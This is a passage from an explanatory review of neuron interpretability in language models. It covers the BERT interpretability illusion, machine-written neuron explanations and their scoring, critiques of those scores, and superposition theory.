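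Someone who had only the Quora questions would have had little reason to doubt the label "song titles". Researchers often check a label on data they did not use to choose it, but a new sample of Quora questions would contain the same kinds of sentences and would probably confirm the label. One could expand the label into a list, such as "song titles or dated events", but the novels already require a third item, and nobody knows how many more other corpora would add.

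### Patterns in neurons, random directions and random sentences

To find out whether neuron 221 was typical, two annotators read the top sentences for 25 neurons and for 33 random directions, each a random weighting of the 768 numbers. They also read 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences. They did not know which kind of set they were reading.

Both annotators saw a pattern for 80% of the neurons, 82% of the random directions and 14% of the random sets. Across the four corpora, each neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average. A stable label would have meant one pattern per neuron, so labels often changed. The average might have been higher if two of the corpora had not drawn on Wikipedia.

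With samples of only 25 neurons and 33 random directions, the true rate for neurons could easily be 15 percentage points higher or lower than the rate for random directions. But the gap between either rate and the rate for random sentences is far too large to be due to chance.

### Where the changing labels come from

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. Two concern BERT's embedding space, the 768-dimensional space in which each sentence is a point whose coordinates are its activations.

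Different corpora occupy different regions of the space. This is unsurprising, since Quora contains short questions, novels contain dialogue and narration, and each corpus covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences. Within a region, sentences that lie close together also tend to resemble each other. The remaining cause is that annotators see patterns where there are none.

A made-up example with two neurons shows how the geometry produces the illusion. Suppose that a question site and an encyclopedia each contain three kinds of sentence, and that sentences of the same kind cluster around one position. The first neuron's activation is the first coordinate. For comparison, the last column gives the activation along another direction, (−0.6, 0.8).

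| Corpus | Kind of sentence | Position | First neuron | Direction (−0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question site | Songs | (4, 1) | 4 | −1.6 |
| Question site | Cooking | (2, 2) | 2 | 0.4 |
| Question site | Money | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.6 |
| Encyclopedia | Dated events | (−1, 5) | −1 | 4.6 |
| Encyclopedia | Animals | (−3, 6) | −3 | 6.6 |
| Encyclopedia | Rivers | (−4, 4) | −4 | 5.6 |

The first neuron's top sentences are all about songs on the question site, but they describe dated events in the encyclopedia. A researcher who searches either source can read its list correctly, but the neuron detects neither songs nor dates. Its activation is just the horizontal position of a sentence, which has no simple name, and every question about money activates the neuron more than any dated event does.

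The other direction, which could have been chosen at random, gives equally clear patterns. The sentences that activate it most are about cooking in the question-site data and about animals in the encyclopedia data.

The labels change because the corpora lie in different regions of the plane. If both corpora contained all six kinds of sentence, the first neuron's top sentences would be about songs in both, and its label would not change. The labels exist because similar sentences lie close together. If sentences about songs were scattered all over the plane, the top sentences would have no common subject, and nobody would have labeled the neuron.

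Merging the corpora before searching would not solve the problem. In the merged list, the first neuron's top sentences are again all about songs, and the sentences about dated events rank far lower. The label "songs" would then look more general, because the search also covered an encyclopedia. It is safer to search each corpus separately, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did, and to also read some sentences with lower activations.

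Annotators seeing patterns that weren't there probably explains only a small part of the results. Both annotators saw a pattern in 14% of the random sets, and each alone may have seen one in many more. But even a rate several times as high for one annotator would not explain why both saw patterns in four fifths of the neurons.

The random sets are still an important control, because interpretability methods can produce convincing results when there is nothing to find. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that several standard methods yield plausible explanations even for untrained networks with random weights. Their title refers to a 2009 neuroscience study that showed a dead salmon in a brain scanner photographs of people in emotional situations. The usual analysis found spots in the fish's brain that seemed to respond to these situations,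 because it did not correct for the number of spots tested.

A network with random weights and a random set of sentences control for different things. The network still applies the same computation to every input, so similar sentences tend to get similar activations, and a direction's top sentences could share a theme without any training. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives. For a neuron's label, one alternative is that any direction would have produced an equally good label.

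### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of direction by how widely activation tracks a concept. Along a global concept direction, a higher activation means more of the concept in any text. Along a dataset-level direction, this is true throughout one dataset but not in others. A local direction tracks the concept only in a small part of activation space.

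In the example above, "songs" is at best a local concept for the first neuron. Questions about cooking activate the neuron more than questions about money, although cooking has no more to do with songs than money does. A dataset-level concept would have to explain how the neuron's activation orders all the questions on the site. For instance, a direction might rank film reviews from harsh to warm at every level of activation, but rank sentences in novels by something unrelated. Top-activating examples cannot distinguish a local concept from a dataset-level one, because they come from one end of the range.

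The published tests of the sentiment neuron all used reviews, so they could not distinguish a global concept from a dataset-level one. They did cover the whole range of activations, whereas a list of top-activating sentences covers only the highest.

The team counted tokens to look for global directions without relying on annotators. They checked every pair of a neuron and a token, and called the pair monotonic if the token became steadily more or steadily less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. For example, a neuron and the word "song" would be a monotonic pair if "song" appeared in 1% of the sentences with the lowest activations and in 2%, 4%, 7% and 12% of the sentences in successively higher bands.

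Within a single corpus, between 23% and 30% of the pairs were monotonic. The chance rate is 1.7%, because five bands with different frequencies can be ordered in 120 ways, and only two of these rise or fall all the way. Only 1.9% of the pairs were monotonic in all four corpora, so about 6% to 8% of the relations that held in one corpus held in all of them.

Still, 1.9% is far more than chance would produce. If the order of the bands were random in every corpus, fewer than one pair in ten million would be monotonic in all four. Bolukbasi and colleagues take this as tentative evidence that some global directions exist.

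That comparison makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because nobody doubts that activations are related to words within each corpus. A better baseline is the share of pairs that would be monotonic in all four corpora if the relations in different corpora were independent. Suppose 30% of pairs are monotonic in each corpus, half of them rising and half falling. Then about 0.1% would rise in all four or fall in all four, which is still much less than 1.9%.

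But some of the excess could come from common words, whose frequencies are less noisy and therefore more likely to show a steady trend in any corpus. In the extreme case, the same quarter of the pairs would be monotonic in every corpus, with each trend going up or down at random. One in eight of those pairs, or about 3% of all pairs, would then go the same way in all four corpora by chance, even if there were no global concepts. The real data are unlikely to be that extreme, so some global directions probably exist, but the count isn't enough to tell how many.

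The test could also miss global concepts. Almost every text on Quora is a question, so question marks there can't become much more frequent as a neuron's activation rises. A neuron that tracked questions perfectly in every other corpus might fail the test for this reason alone. The same would happen with a concept that authors express in different words in novels and encyclopedias.

### Why the random directions matter as much as the changing labels

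Both annotators rarely saw a pattern in random sentences, so a pattern in a neuron's top sentences is good evidence that its activation is related to something in the text. But random directions showed patterns just as often as neurons did, so a pattern is not evidence that the neuron is a special unit of the model. The annotators' results are evidence that BERT places similar sentences close together in its activation space, so that the sentences furthest along almost any direction will be similar to each other.

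Without random directions for comparison, the study would have found that 80% of BERT's neurons seemed interpretable, and many readers would have taken this as a success for single-neuron interpretation.

More data might solve the problem of labels that change with the dataset. A researcher could search ten corpora instead of one and keep only the labels that hold in all of them. But even if this produced 768 labels that were correct on every text, it would not solve the second problem. If random directions could be labelled just as well, one could rotate the axes any number of times and get another 768 correct labels each time. Nothing would show that the first set described the parts of the model better than the others.

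Studying random directions instead of single neurons does not avoid the first problem either. Bolukbasi and colleagues report that the illusion also affects linear combinations of activations, so a researcher who labels directions from the top examples in one corpus can make the same mistake.

Szegedy and colleagues had found the same tie in image networks. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* counts their paper among the origins of the modern debate about neurons with several meanings. But the stricter test in Network Dissection had favored single units.

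That disagreement suggests a weakness in the BERT comparison. The annotators only had to see some pattern, and about four fifths of both neurons and random directions met this lenient standard. Neurons might still have narrower patterns than random directions, or patterns that generalize better to a new corpus. A stricter test, closer to the one in Network Dissection, could reveal such a difference. It might also find none, because BERT's summary vector differs in an important way from a layer of an image classifier.

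### What counted as a neuron

The "neurons" in this study are coordinates of the residual stream, a vector that passes between parts of the network. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) explain in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* why such coordinates should, in theory, have no special meaning. Layers read from and write to the stream only through weighted sums, so one can rotate the stream and adjust all the weights to match without changing the model's outputs.

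Suppose the stream contains the vector (3, 4), and the next layer applies the weights (1, 0) to it, which gives 3. Rotating the vector by 90 degrees turns it into (−4, 3). If the weights rotate too, they become (0, 1), and the result is still 3. The number that was in the first coordinate is now in the second, and the rest of the network is unaffected. With most other angles, each coordinate would be a mixture of the original two.

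This does not work for an MLP neuron, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. If the function sets negative values to zero, (3, −4) becomes (3, 0). Rotating (3, −4) by 90 degrees first gives (4, 3), which the function leaves unchanged, so the −4 survives as a 4 instead of becoming zero. The nonlinearity gives each MLP neuron a role that a random mixture of neurons does not have. The units of an image classifier are special for the same reason. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons can be interpreted after all, but they mean only MLP neurons.

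So the coordinates of BERT's summary vector should do no better than random directions, and the annotators' results agree with this. For the same reason, the tie in BERT is weak evidence about MLP neurons. The changing labels are more worrying for MLP neurons than the tie is, because their top-activating examples also come from a particular corpus.

In practice, the coordinates of a residual stream are not quite arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues studied a transformer with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates, and found that 20 to 60 coordinates in a typical layer sometimes took extremely large values. If the coordinates were arbitrary, large values would be spread over many of them. The extremes disappeared when they measured the same activations along randomly rotated axes.

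To find the cause, they changed the normalization step so that it treated all directions alike, but this made no difference. Models that had to pass information between layers through random rotations learned just as well as ordinary ones, so transformers don't need these special coordinates. The researchers suspect the cause is Adam, the usual training algorithm, which adjusts its step size separately for each weight, but they did not prove it. An unusually large value does not make a coordinate easier to label.

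One later test did find an advantage for coordinates. *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* describes a 2023 experiment on Pythia-70M, a small language model. It scored machine-written labels by how well another model could predict activations from them. Coordinates of the residual stream scored higher than random directions. But many coordinates stayed high throughout a whole passage, such as one made up largely of numbers. A label such as "numeric values, sequences, and lists" was enough to tell these passages from random ones, but it was almost no help in predicting which words within a passage raised the activation.

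The advantage over random directions therefore seems real, but it is partly in recognizing kinds of text. This could make the illusion worse for a researcher with a single corpus, because a coordinate that is high throughout one kind of text will fit any label that describes that text.

A coordinate's meaning can also depend on how strongly it activates. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) identified the residual-stream coordinate that best represented apostrophes in a Pythia model and found that it carried different information in different ranges of activation. A label based on its highest values would therefore have been incomplete even within one corpus.

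Bolukbasi and colleagues studied one model, mainly its last layer, though they report similar results from brief checks of layers 2 and 7. They also examined only a small fraction of the 768 coordinates. Their results show that the illusion exists and isn't rare in BERT, but they aren't enough to estimate how many labels would change in another model.

### Searching for a neuron's ideal word

Another study of BERT avoided having to choose a corpus. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) adapted a method that earlier researchers had used to synthesize the image that most strongly activates a unit. They wanted to know whether the input that most strongly activates a BERT neuron resembles any word.

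BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, and a word normally enters the model as a list of 30,522 numbers that are all 0 except for a single 1. Feature textualization lets these numbers take any value. It starts from random numbers and adjusts them over 5,000 steps to raise the neuron's activation, as in image synthesis. The result is an artificial word that may lie between real words or far from all of them.

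The team did this for 924 neurons, 77 in each of BERT's 12 layers. Each neuron was again one coordinate of a layer's 768-number output, not an MLP neuron. For each neuron, they also tried every token in the vocabulary to find the one that activated it most.

The artificial words produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.3 for the best real words. The artificial words also did not resemble any real words. Their average cosine similarity to the nearest real word was 0.12, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. For comparison, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit".

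For one neuron in the last layer, the words nearest to its ideal input were "contradictory", "cerambycidae" (a family of beetles) and "conflicting". Ignoring the beetles and labeling the neuron "contradiction" would be misleading, because the similarities were between 0.16 and 0.19, and about half the vocabulary is that similar to a word like "sofa". For 99.7% of the neurons, the word nearest to the ideal input was not the word that activated the neuron most.

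Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons in BERT do not encode words. This is probably right, but the 3% figure is weak support for it. A thermometer that can measure 1,000 degrees can still measure the weather using only a few percent of its range. Whether a label fits a neuron depends on how the neuron's activation varies over the inputs that the model actually receives, and an artificial word far from all real ones may reveal little about that. The team acknowledge that their ideal inputs may be adversarial, which means the inputs exploit quirks of the network that real text never triggers.

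The test also used one word at a time. A neuron that tracked dated historical events would not be expected to respond strongly to any isolated word, so the results do not rule out labels that describe phrases or whole sentences.

The team then synthesized inputs for groups of neurons. For each of 100 words, they selected the neurons whose activation on that word came closest to their own maximum, then searched for an input that activated the whole group. With groups of 10 neurons, the real word nearest to the synthesized input was never the original word. It was the original word 48% of the time with 100 neurons, 67% with 250 and 65% with 450. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that BERT encodes a word in a cluster of roughly 250 to 450 neurons.

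They concede that this may seem circular, since they chose the neurons because the word activated them. An input that activates all of them is therefore likely to resemble the word. The size of the group may also reflect geometry more than storage, since each neuron adds one constraint to the input and it takes many constraints to pin down a point in 768-dimensional space. The experiment does show that the method can recover a word when the target contains enough information about it, so its failure with single neurons was not simply due to a broken search.

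### How later researchers used the result

No one seems to have directly replicated the annotation experiment, on BERT or on a newer model. Later researchers have mostly accepted the result and discussed what it applies to.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) gives reasons why the neurons it studies, which each promote one particular next token, might escape the illusion. It suggests that they behave more consistently across contexts than the neurons in BERT's summary vector. It also takes its examples from the Pile, a large collection of many smaller datasets, and each neuron's top examples came from at least two of them.

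The first reason is plausible, because a neuron's effect on the next token depends on its outgoing weights, which do not change with the dataset. But it supports only a label for what the neuron does to the output, and the inputs that activate the neuron could still differ between corpora. The second reason is weaker. Two datasets are not many to test on when neuron 221 needed three labels for four corpora, and the top examples from a merged collection can hide what a neuron does in parts of the collection that supply none of those examples. The paper accepts that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum only in specific contexts.

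*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) draws the lesson that researchers should choose their test data carefully or confirm an explanation on several datasets. This is sound advice for the problem of changing labels, but it doesn't address the problem of the random directions. For that, researchers also have to score directions other than neurons on the same data.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists the BERT result among the observations that led researchers to abandon neurons, then reexamines the case against them using MLP neurons in newer models.

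In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a short essay on recent claims by Tigges, Kowal and their co-authors, testingthewaters (2026) returns to the question of data and asks which prompts and documents those claims rest on. Testingthewaters argues that an explanation is most useful if it predicts what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, and proposes testing neuron descriptions on texts unlike ordinary prose, such as random strings of words, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and sequences whose rule the model can only learn from the prompt itself.

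## Machine-written explanations of neurons, put to the test

The BERT results suggest checking labels on several corpora, which adds to work that was already slow. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that an expert needed about 3.6 minutes per neuron. At that pace, labeling the 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI language model, would take about 18,000 hours. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) instead used GPT-4 both to write the labels and to score them.

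### Writing a label and scoring it

In this method, GPT-4 serves as both explainer and simulator. The explainer receives the passages that activate a neuron most, along with each token's activation, and writes a short label. The simulator receives only the label and a set of passages, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations over all the tokens. It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real values, and 0 if the two are unrelated.

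Suppose the label is "days of the week" and the scoring text is just "We met on Friday in March". The last column shows the predictions for a broader label.

| Word | Real activation | Predicted from "days of the week" | Predicted from "days and months" |
|---|---|---|---|
| We | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| met | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Friday | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| in | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| March | 4 | 0 | 10 |

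The correlation is calculated from each value's difference from its column's mean. For the first label, the products of the paired differences add up to 60, and the squared differences add up to 56 for the real values and 83.3 for the predictions. The score is 60 / √(56 × 83.3), or 0.88, which is high even though the label misses March entirely. The second label scores 0.93. The score also doesn't depend on the predictions' scale, so predicting 5 instead of 10 for Friday would make no difference.

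Most real scores were far lower. Choi and colleagues report an average of 0.151. In its summary, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI reported more than 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8 but acknowledged that the vast majority of the labels score poorly. *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP neurons* puts the number scoring above 0.7 at 5,203, or 1.7% of the total. According to OpenAI, most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting.

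A label's score depends heavily on the passages used to test it. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability* that Bills and colleagues scored labels both on random text and on a mixture of random and top-activating passages. Scores were low on random text and higher on the mixture. The published scores of 0.8 and above come from mixtures of five top-activating passages and five random ones.

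Random text is closer to what the model normally processes, but a small sample of it is a poor test of a neuron that is rarely active. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a unit that responds to Socrates and to Los Angeles, and is active on about 0.01% of tokens. Five random passages of 64 tokens would miss both topics about 97% of the time. The label "Socrates" would then correctly predict no activity, but so would any other label for something rare. Adding top passages ensures that the neuron is active somewhere, but if all those passages are about Socrates, the score will not show that the label omits Los Angeles.

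Bills and colleagues also looked for directions that were easier to explain than neurons. They started from random directions in one layer, had GPT-4 label each direction and simulate its activations, and adjusted the direction to match the simulation better. After repeated rounds, the directions' average score for this match was 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. But the procedure had tuned the directions, unlike the neurons, to raise this score.

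### All and only the inputs in the label

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the highest-scoring labels by drawing 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 whose labels scored at least 0.8. They read each label as a claim that the neuron is active on everything the label covers and nothing else.

The researchers tested whether the neuron was active on everything the label covers by having GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each one in a sentence. They tested whether it was active on nothing else by searching a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and having GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fit the label. They checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% of them valid, and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones.

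On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the inputs that their labels covered (precision), and the labels covered 50% of the inputs that activated the neurons (recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, averaged 0.56. The score was zero when the team paired labels with random neurons, so the labels contained information about their neurons.

One neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. It was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. A neuron labeled "color-related words" was inactive on "magenta" but active in a sentence about a woman who opened a bakery.

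The test was strict because it counted any activation above zero, even though GPT-4 had written the labels to fit strong activations. A higher threshold would probably have raised recall and lowered precision. Some errors may also come from the labels' wording. More than 30% of all GPT-2 XL labels contain the phrase "related to", and a label such as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves it unclear whether the neuron should respond to question marks.

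The 300 labels were among the best-scoring, with original scores between 0.8 and 1. Within that range, a label's score had a correlation of −0.1 with its F1, so a higher score was no reason to trust a label more. The score could still be useful over its full range.

Huang and colleagues give a simple example of how a bad label can score well. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label covers is wrong, but the simulator makes a mistake only if "2001" appears in the scoring text. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of five random passages does is about 0.5%. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by writing sentences that contained the words in the label.

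They also tested whether groups of neurons would fit a label better. A trained classifier that combined 16 neurons with similar labels reached an F1 of 0.73, but with 16 random neurons it reached 0.69, so most of its success did not depend on choosing neurons by their labels. Donnelly and Roegiest had found something similar for sentiment, using random sets of neurons.

### Too broad and too narrow

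We should expect both kinds of error when the explainer receives only the strongest activations. The label is likely to omit anything that activates the neuron more weakly or, as with the BERT labels, anything rare in the corpus.

The explainer also isn't shown passages where the supposed concept appears but the neuron stays inactive. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, gives the example of a unit that responds to "stop" only after "don't". Someone who notices "stop" in every top passage might label the unit "stop", which is too broad. Only a passage with "stop" in another context would expose the mistake.

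A label can be too broad or too narrow, and a single measure can miss one of these errors completely. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* describes an imaginary neuron that activates only on pictures of pets. The label "animal" is too broad, but it has perfect recall because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal. "Dog" is too narrow, but it has perfect precision because every picture of a dog activates the neuron. Simulation on top passages is closer to a test of recall, so it tends to miss labels that are too broad.

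One remedy is to look for counterexamples. OpenAI reports that scores rose when GPT-4 proposed counterexamples and revised its labels after seeing the neuron's activations on them. *NeuronScope* (2026) also uses activations to revise labels, but first splits a neuron's label into several meanings, arguing that a single description of a polysemantic neuron tends to be vague. Splitting can make a label less vague, but a longer list of meanings is also more likely to fit any given passage, so it needs testing on text the explainer hasn't seen.

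### Changing the neuron

Even a label that fits all the inputs would not show that the model uses the neuron for the labeled concept. Huang and colleagues tested this with prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", which GPT-2 XL completes correctly. They ran the model on this prompt but gave the neuron the activation it has when 2000 replaces 2023 in the prompt. If the neuron carries the year to the rest of the model, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001.

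They used similar tasks for numbers, verbs, places and expressions of time, such as converting miles to kilometers and naming a country's capital. In each task, they swapped the activations of a growing share of the neurons, starting with those most strongly linked to the concept according to GPT-4's labels and scores. They compared this with choosing neurons at random and with choosing them by how well their activations tracked the relevant words in the test prompts.

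Swapping the neurons chosen by their labels changed the answers about as often as swapping random neurons did. Neurons chosen by labels about numbers did better than random ones, but much worse than neurons chosen by their activations. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked the relevant words accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. The team found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as the label predicted.

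As with ablation, a null result for a single neuron is weak evidence against its label. The comparison with the activation-based choice is also somewhat unfair, since only that method used the test prompts. The tie with random neurons is harder to dismiss, because if the labels had identified the neurons that carry years or places, swapping those neurons should have changed the answers more often than swapping random ones.

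Bills and colleagues had proposed a causal test of their own, ablation scoring. It replaces a neuron's real activations with ones simulated from its label and measures how much the model's next-token predictions change. It then divides this change by the change caused by fixing the neuron at its average, and subtracts the result from 1. If the simulation causes 0.4 times as much change as fixing the neuron does, the label scores 0.6. Because the test required a lot of computation, they mostly used correlation, which they had found to be a reasonable substitute.

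Of the two causal tests, ablation scoring measures whether the simulated activations are a good enough replacement for the real ones, whatever the neuron does, while the swapping test measures whether the neuron controls the behavior that a reader would expect from its label.

### Better labels from Transluce

Choi and colleagues, at the research organization Transluce, labeled all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a newer and larger model than GPT-2 XL. These neurons can take strongly negative values, so they gave each neuron one label for its most positive activations and another for its most negative. One neuron was most positive on phrases such as "east coast" and most negative on places in the Pacific Northwest.

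The team marked the most active tokens in each passage, which worked better than listing an activation for every token. The main improvement was to generate many labels for each neuron and keep the highest-scoring one. For a neuron that responds to pieces of words such as "ab", "LAB" and "CAB", a label that mentioned stability and reliability scored 0.08, while one that listed the word pieces scored 0.86.

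Scoring so many labels with a large simulator would have been too expensive, so the team trained a small model to predict activations. They also trained the explainer on the best labels from earlier rounds, then had it write 25 new labels for each neuron and kept the best one. The project cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron.

On 100 neurons, the automated labels scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's labels scored 0.55. The expert was one of the researchers and could revise the labels to improve their scores. With a standard simulator without special training, the averages were 0.38 and 0.34, respectively. This was clear progress on writing labels, since Bills and colleagues had found GPT-4's labels worse than human ones.

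Transluce's score of 0.61 is not directly comparable with the previous 0.151. The model, the corpus and the simulator were all different, and Transluce scored its labels on 20 top passages and 5 random ones, compared with 5 of each in the earlier work. Replacing the trained simulator with the standard one lowered Transluce's score from 0.61 to 0.38. Choi and colleagues warn that the trained simulator may have learned links between labels and activations that a human reader would not understand.

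The new method doesn't solve the problem of labels that are too narrow or too broad. The explainer still received only top-activating passages, and most of the text used for scoring was top-activating too. Choi and colleagues sometimes found that a behavior depended on neurons whose activations were below the range their labels described. They also found that some neurons with labels about the Bible were active on unrelated text, and concluded that users need more precise labels.

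### What the scores measure

Later evaluations cast doubt on the scores themselves. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) re-examined 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons, for which GPT-4's simulations had an average score of 0.160. Chen compared these simulations with a rule that ignores the explanation and predicts that the neuron is active on every token of the five top passages, which OpenAI's files list first, and inactive on everything else. The rule had an average score of 0.227 and beat GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons.

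GPT-4 did not see the order of the passages, so it can't have used this shortcut. But the result shows that such a score is easy to get by telling active passages from inactive ones, without knowing which words activate the neuron.

The labels were still informative. Chen gave the same labels and passages to Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text, and the average score was 0.197. It fell to 0.017 when Chen shuffled the labels among the neurons. The small gain over GPT-4 suggests that a better simulator alone would not give most of these labels good scores.

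Researchers now use similar tests on the features that a second network learns as a replacement for neurons, and those tests have similar weaknesses. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, used a test called fuzzing, in which a model sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. Chen found that many stored passages had been cropped to put the strongest activation in the middle. On 500 features, answering "yes" whenever the middle token was marked was 97.9% accurate, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the labels. Chen had to reconstruct the marks, and the few informative cases showed no sign that the models had used this shortcut.

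van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested whether such features keep their scores when researchers repeat the procedure. They estimated how much of the variation in simulation scores came from lasting differences between features. When they only reworded the labels, the share was 86% in one model and 93% in the other. When they drew a new random set of activating passages, it was about zero. A feature's place among the best-explained features was therefore mostly a matter of which passages the researchers happened to draw.

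Nobody seems to have repeated this test on neurons. If neuron scores are even partly as unstable, some of the 1,700 neurons with scores above 0.8 got them by luck, which would help explain why their labels did so badly in the tests by Huang and colleagues.

Human evaluation can have these problems too. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues point out in *Beyond Top Activations* that crowdsourced studies typically show people only the inputs with the highest activations, which makes the results unreliable.

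There is much less evidence on how well labels predict a neuron's effects. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, list 11 studies that scored descriptions by simulation and only three that intervened on the model. They call for more causal evaluation and note that a high simulation score may reflect the simulator's skill at finding patterns.

Part of the difficulty is that a description of a neuron's inputs doesn't specify its effects. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on periods. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help count sentences. *ADAG* (2026) therefore uses separate prompts to describe the text that activates a neuron and the continuations the neuron contributes to. Only the second description could distinguish between the two possible roles of the period neuron.

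## Why many researchers replaced neurons with learned features

By 2023, many researchers were training a second network to find directions in a layer that might be easier to label than its neurons. In their papers, they mostly justified this by citing polysemantic neurons and a theory of why they form. They relied less on experiments that removed neurons or tested neuron labels on new text.

### A neuron for cat faces and car fronts

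The standard example is a unit in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). *Feature Visualization* pointed it out in 2017, and *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes it as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The images synthesized to excite it contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so the unit does not seem to be detecting a shape that cats and cars share.

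Neurons with several meanings make it hard to follow a computation from layer to layer. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and the weight alone doesn't show which of them matter.

Even so, *Zoom In* mostly defended neurons. After thousands of hours of studying them, Olah and colleagues concluded that the typical neuron in an image classifier is understandable. Their best case was a family of units that detect curves at different angles. They used artificial curves and rotated images to check when each unit responded, and worked out from the weights how the units combine simpler detectors to detect curves. They also set weights by hand to make a replacement that behaved much like the original. This is far better evidence than a set of images that most activate a unit, though they acknowledge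 that it doesn't rule out a rare second cause of activation.

Olah and colleagues also found a clean unit in a middle layer of InceptionV1 that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no such unit. Instead, the network spreads the information about cars over several units that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. A later layer can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as they don't appear together.

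### Why rare concepts can share neurons

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) turned this suggestion into a theory. A layer with n neurons can have only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A layer could therefore represent far more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction. The drawback is interference, because one concept slightly changes the activation along the directions of others.

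Interference does little harm if the concepts are rare. Suppose that cat faces and car fronts share a neuron, and that each appears independently in 1% of images. Only about one image in 10,000 would contain both. If each appeared in half of all images, a quarter would contain both.

The shared neuron can't distinguish a cat from a car by itself, but it can in combination with other neurons. For example, four neurons can represent six concepts if each concept activates a different pair. Suppose cats activate neurons 1 and 2, and cars activate neurons 1 and 3. A later unit can detect cats by adding the activations of neurons 1 and 2, subtracting 1, and setting any negative result to zero. A cat alone gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and a car alone gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.

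These four neurons represent six concepts, each with a different pair of neurons, so each neuron responds to three unrelated concepts. The scheme fails if a cat and a car appear together, because neurons 2 and 3 are both active and the network also detects the concept that pair represents. But if the six concepts are independent and each appears in 1% of images, two or more appear together in only about 0.15% of images.

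*Toy Models of Superposition* tested the theory on small networks that had to compress five artificial concepts into two numbers and then recover them. Errors counted more for some concepts than for others. When the concepts were always present, the network kept only the two most important ones. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

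A network can store two concepts in the same number with little error if both are rare. Suppose it stores cats as +1 and cars as −1, and a later layer treats positive values as cats and negative values as cars. This fails only when both are present, because the values cancel and the network misses both, for a squared error of 2. If each concept appears independently with probability p, the average error is 2p². If the network instead stores only cats and always guesses p for cars, the average error is p(1 − p). Sharing the number is better when p is below one third. At p = 0.01, the error from sharing is about a fiftieth of the error from dropping cars.

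Researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere reproduced the main results from small toy networks, so there is little doubt about how those networks behave. "Toy Models of Superposition" says it is very unclear how much carries over to real networks, and work from 2026 challenges the idea that superposition explains most of what researchers see in real networks.

Superposition is also only one explanation of polysemantic neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a layer with fewer concepts than neurons, where the concepts' directions don't line up with the neurons. Each neuron would respond to a mixture of concepts, but a rotation would recover every concept, which is impossible under superposition. A reader's comment on the essay adds that a neuron may track a single concept that the researcher doesn't recognize. For example, activation along a direction that tracked entropy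 would rise both when a system warms up and when two gases mix, and someone who didn't know thermodynamics would probably call that direction polysemantic.

### One neuron, two corpora, two labels

A neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts would get different labels from different datasets. Its top-activating examples would all show cat faces in a collection of pet photos without cars, and car fronts in a collection of street photos without cats. Either label would also fit new photos from the same source.

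As with the BERT corpora, merging the collections might not reveal the mistake. If cats activate the neuron more strongly than cars do, the top examples may still all show cats.

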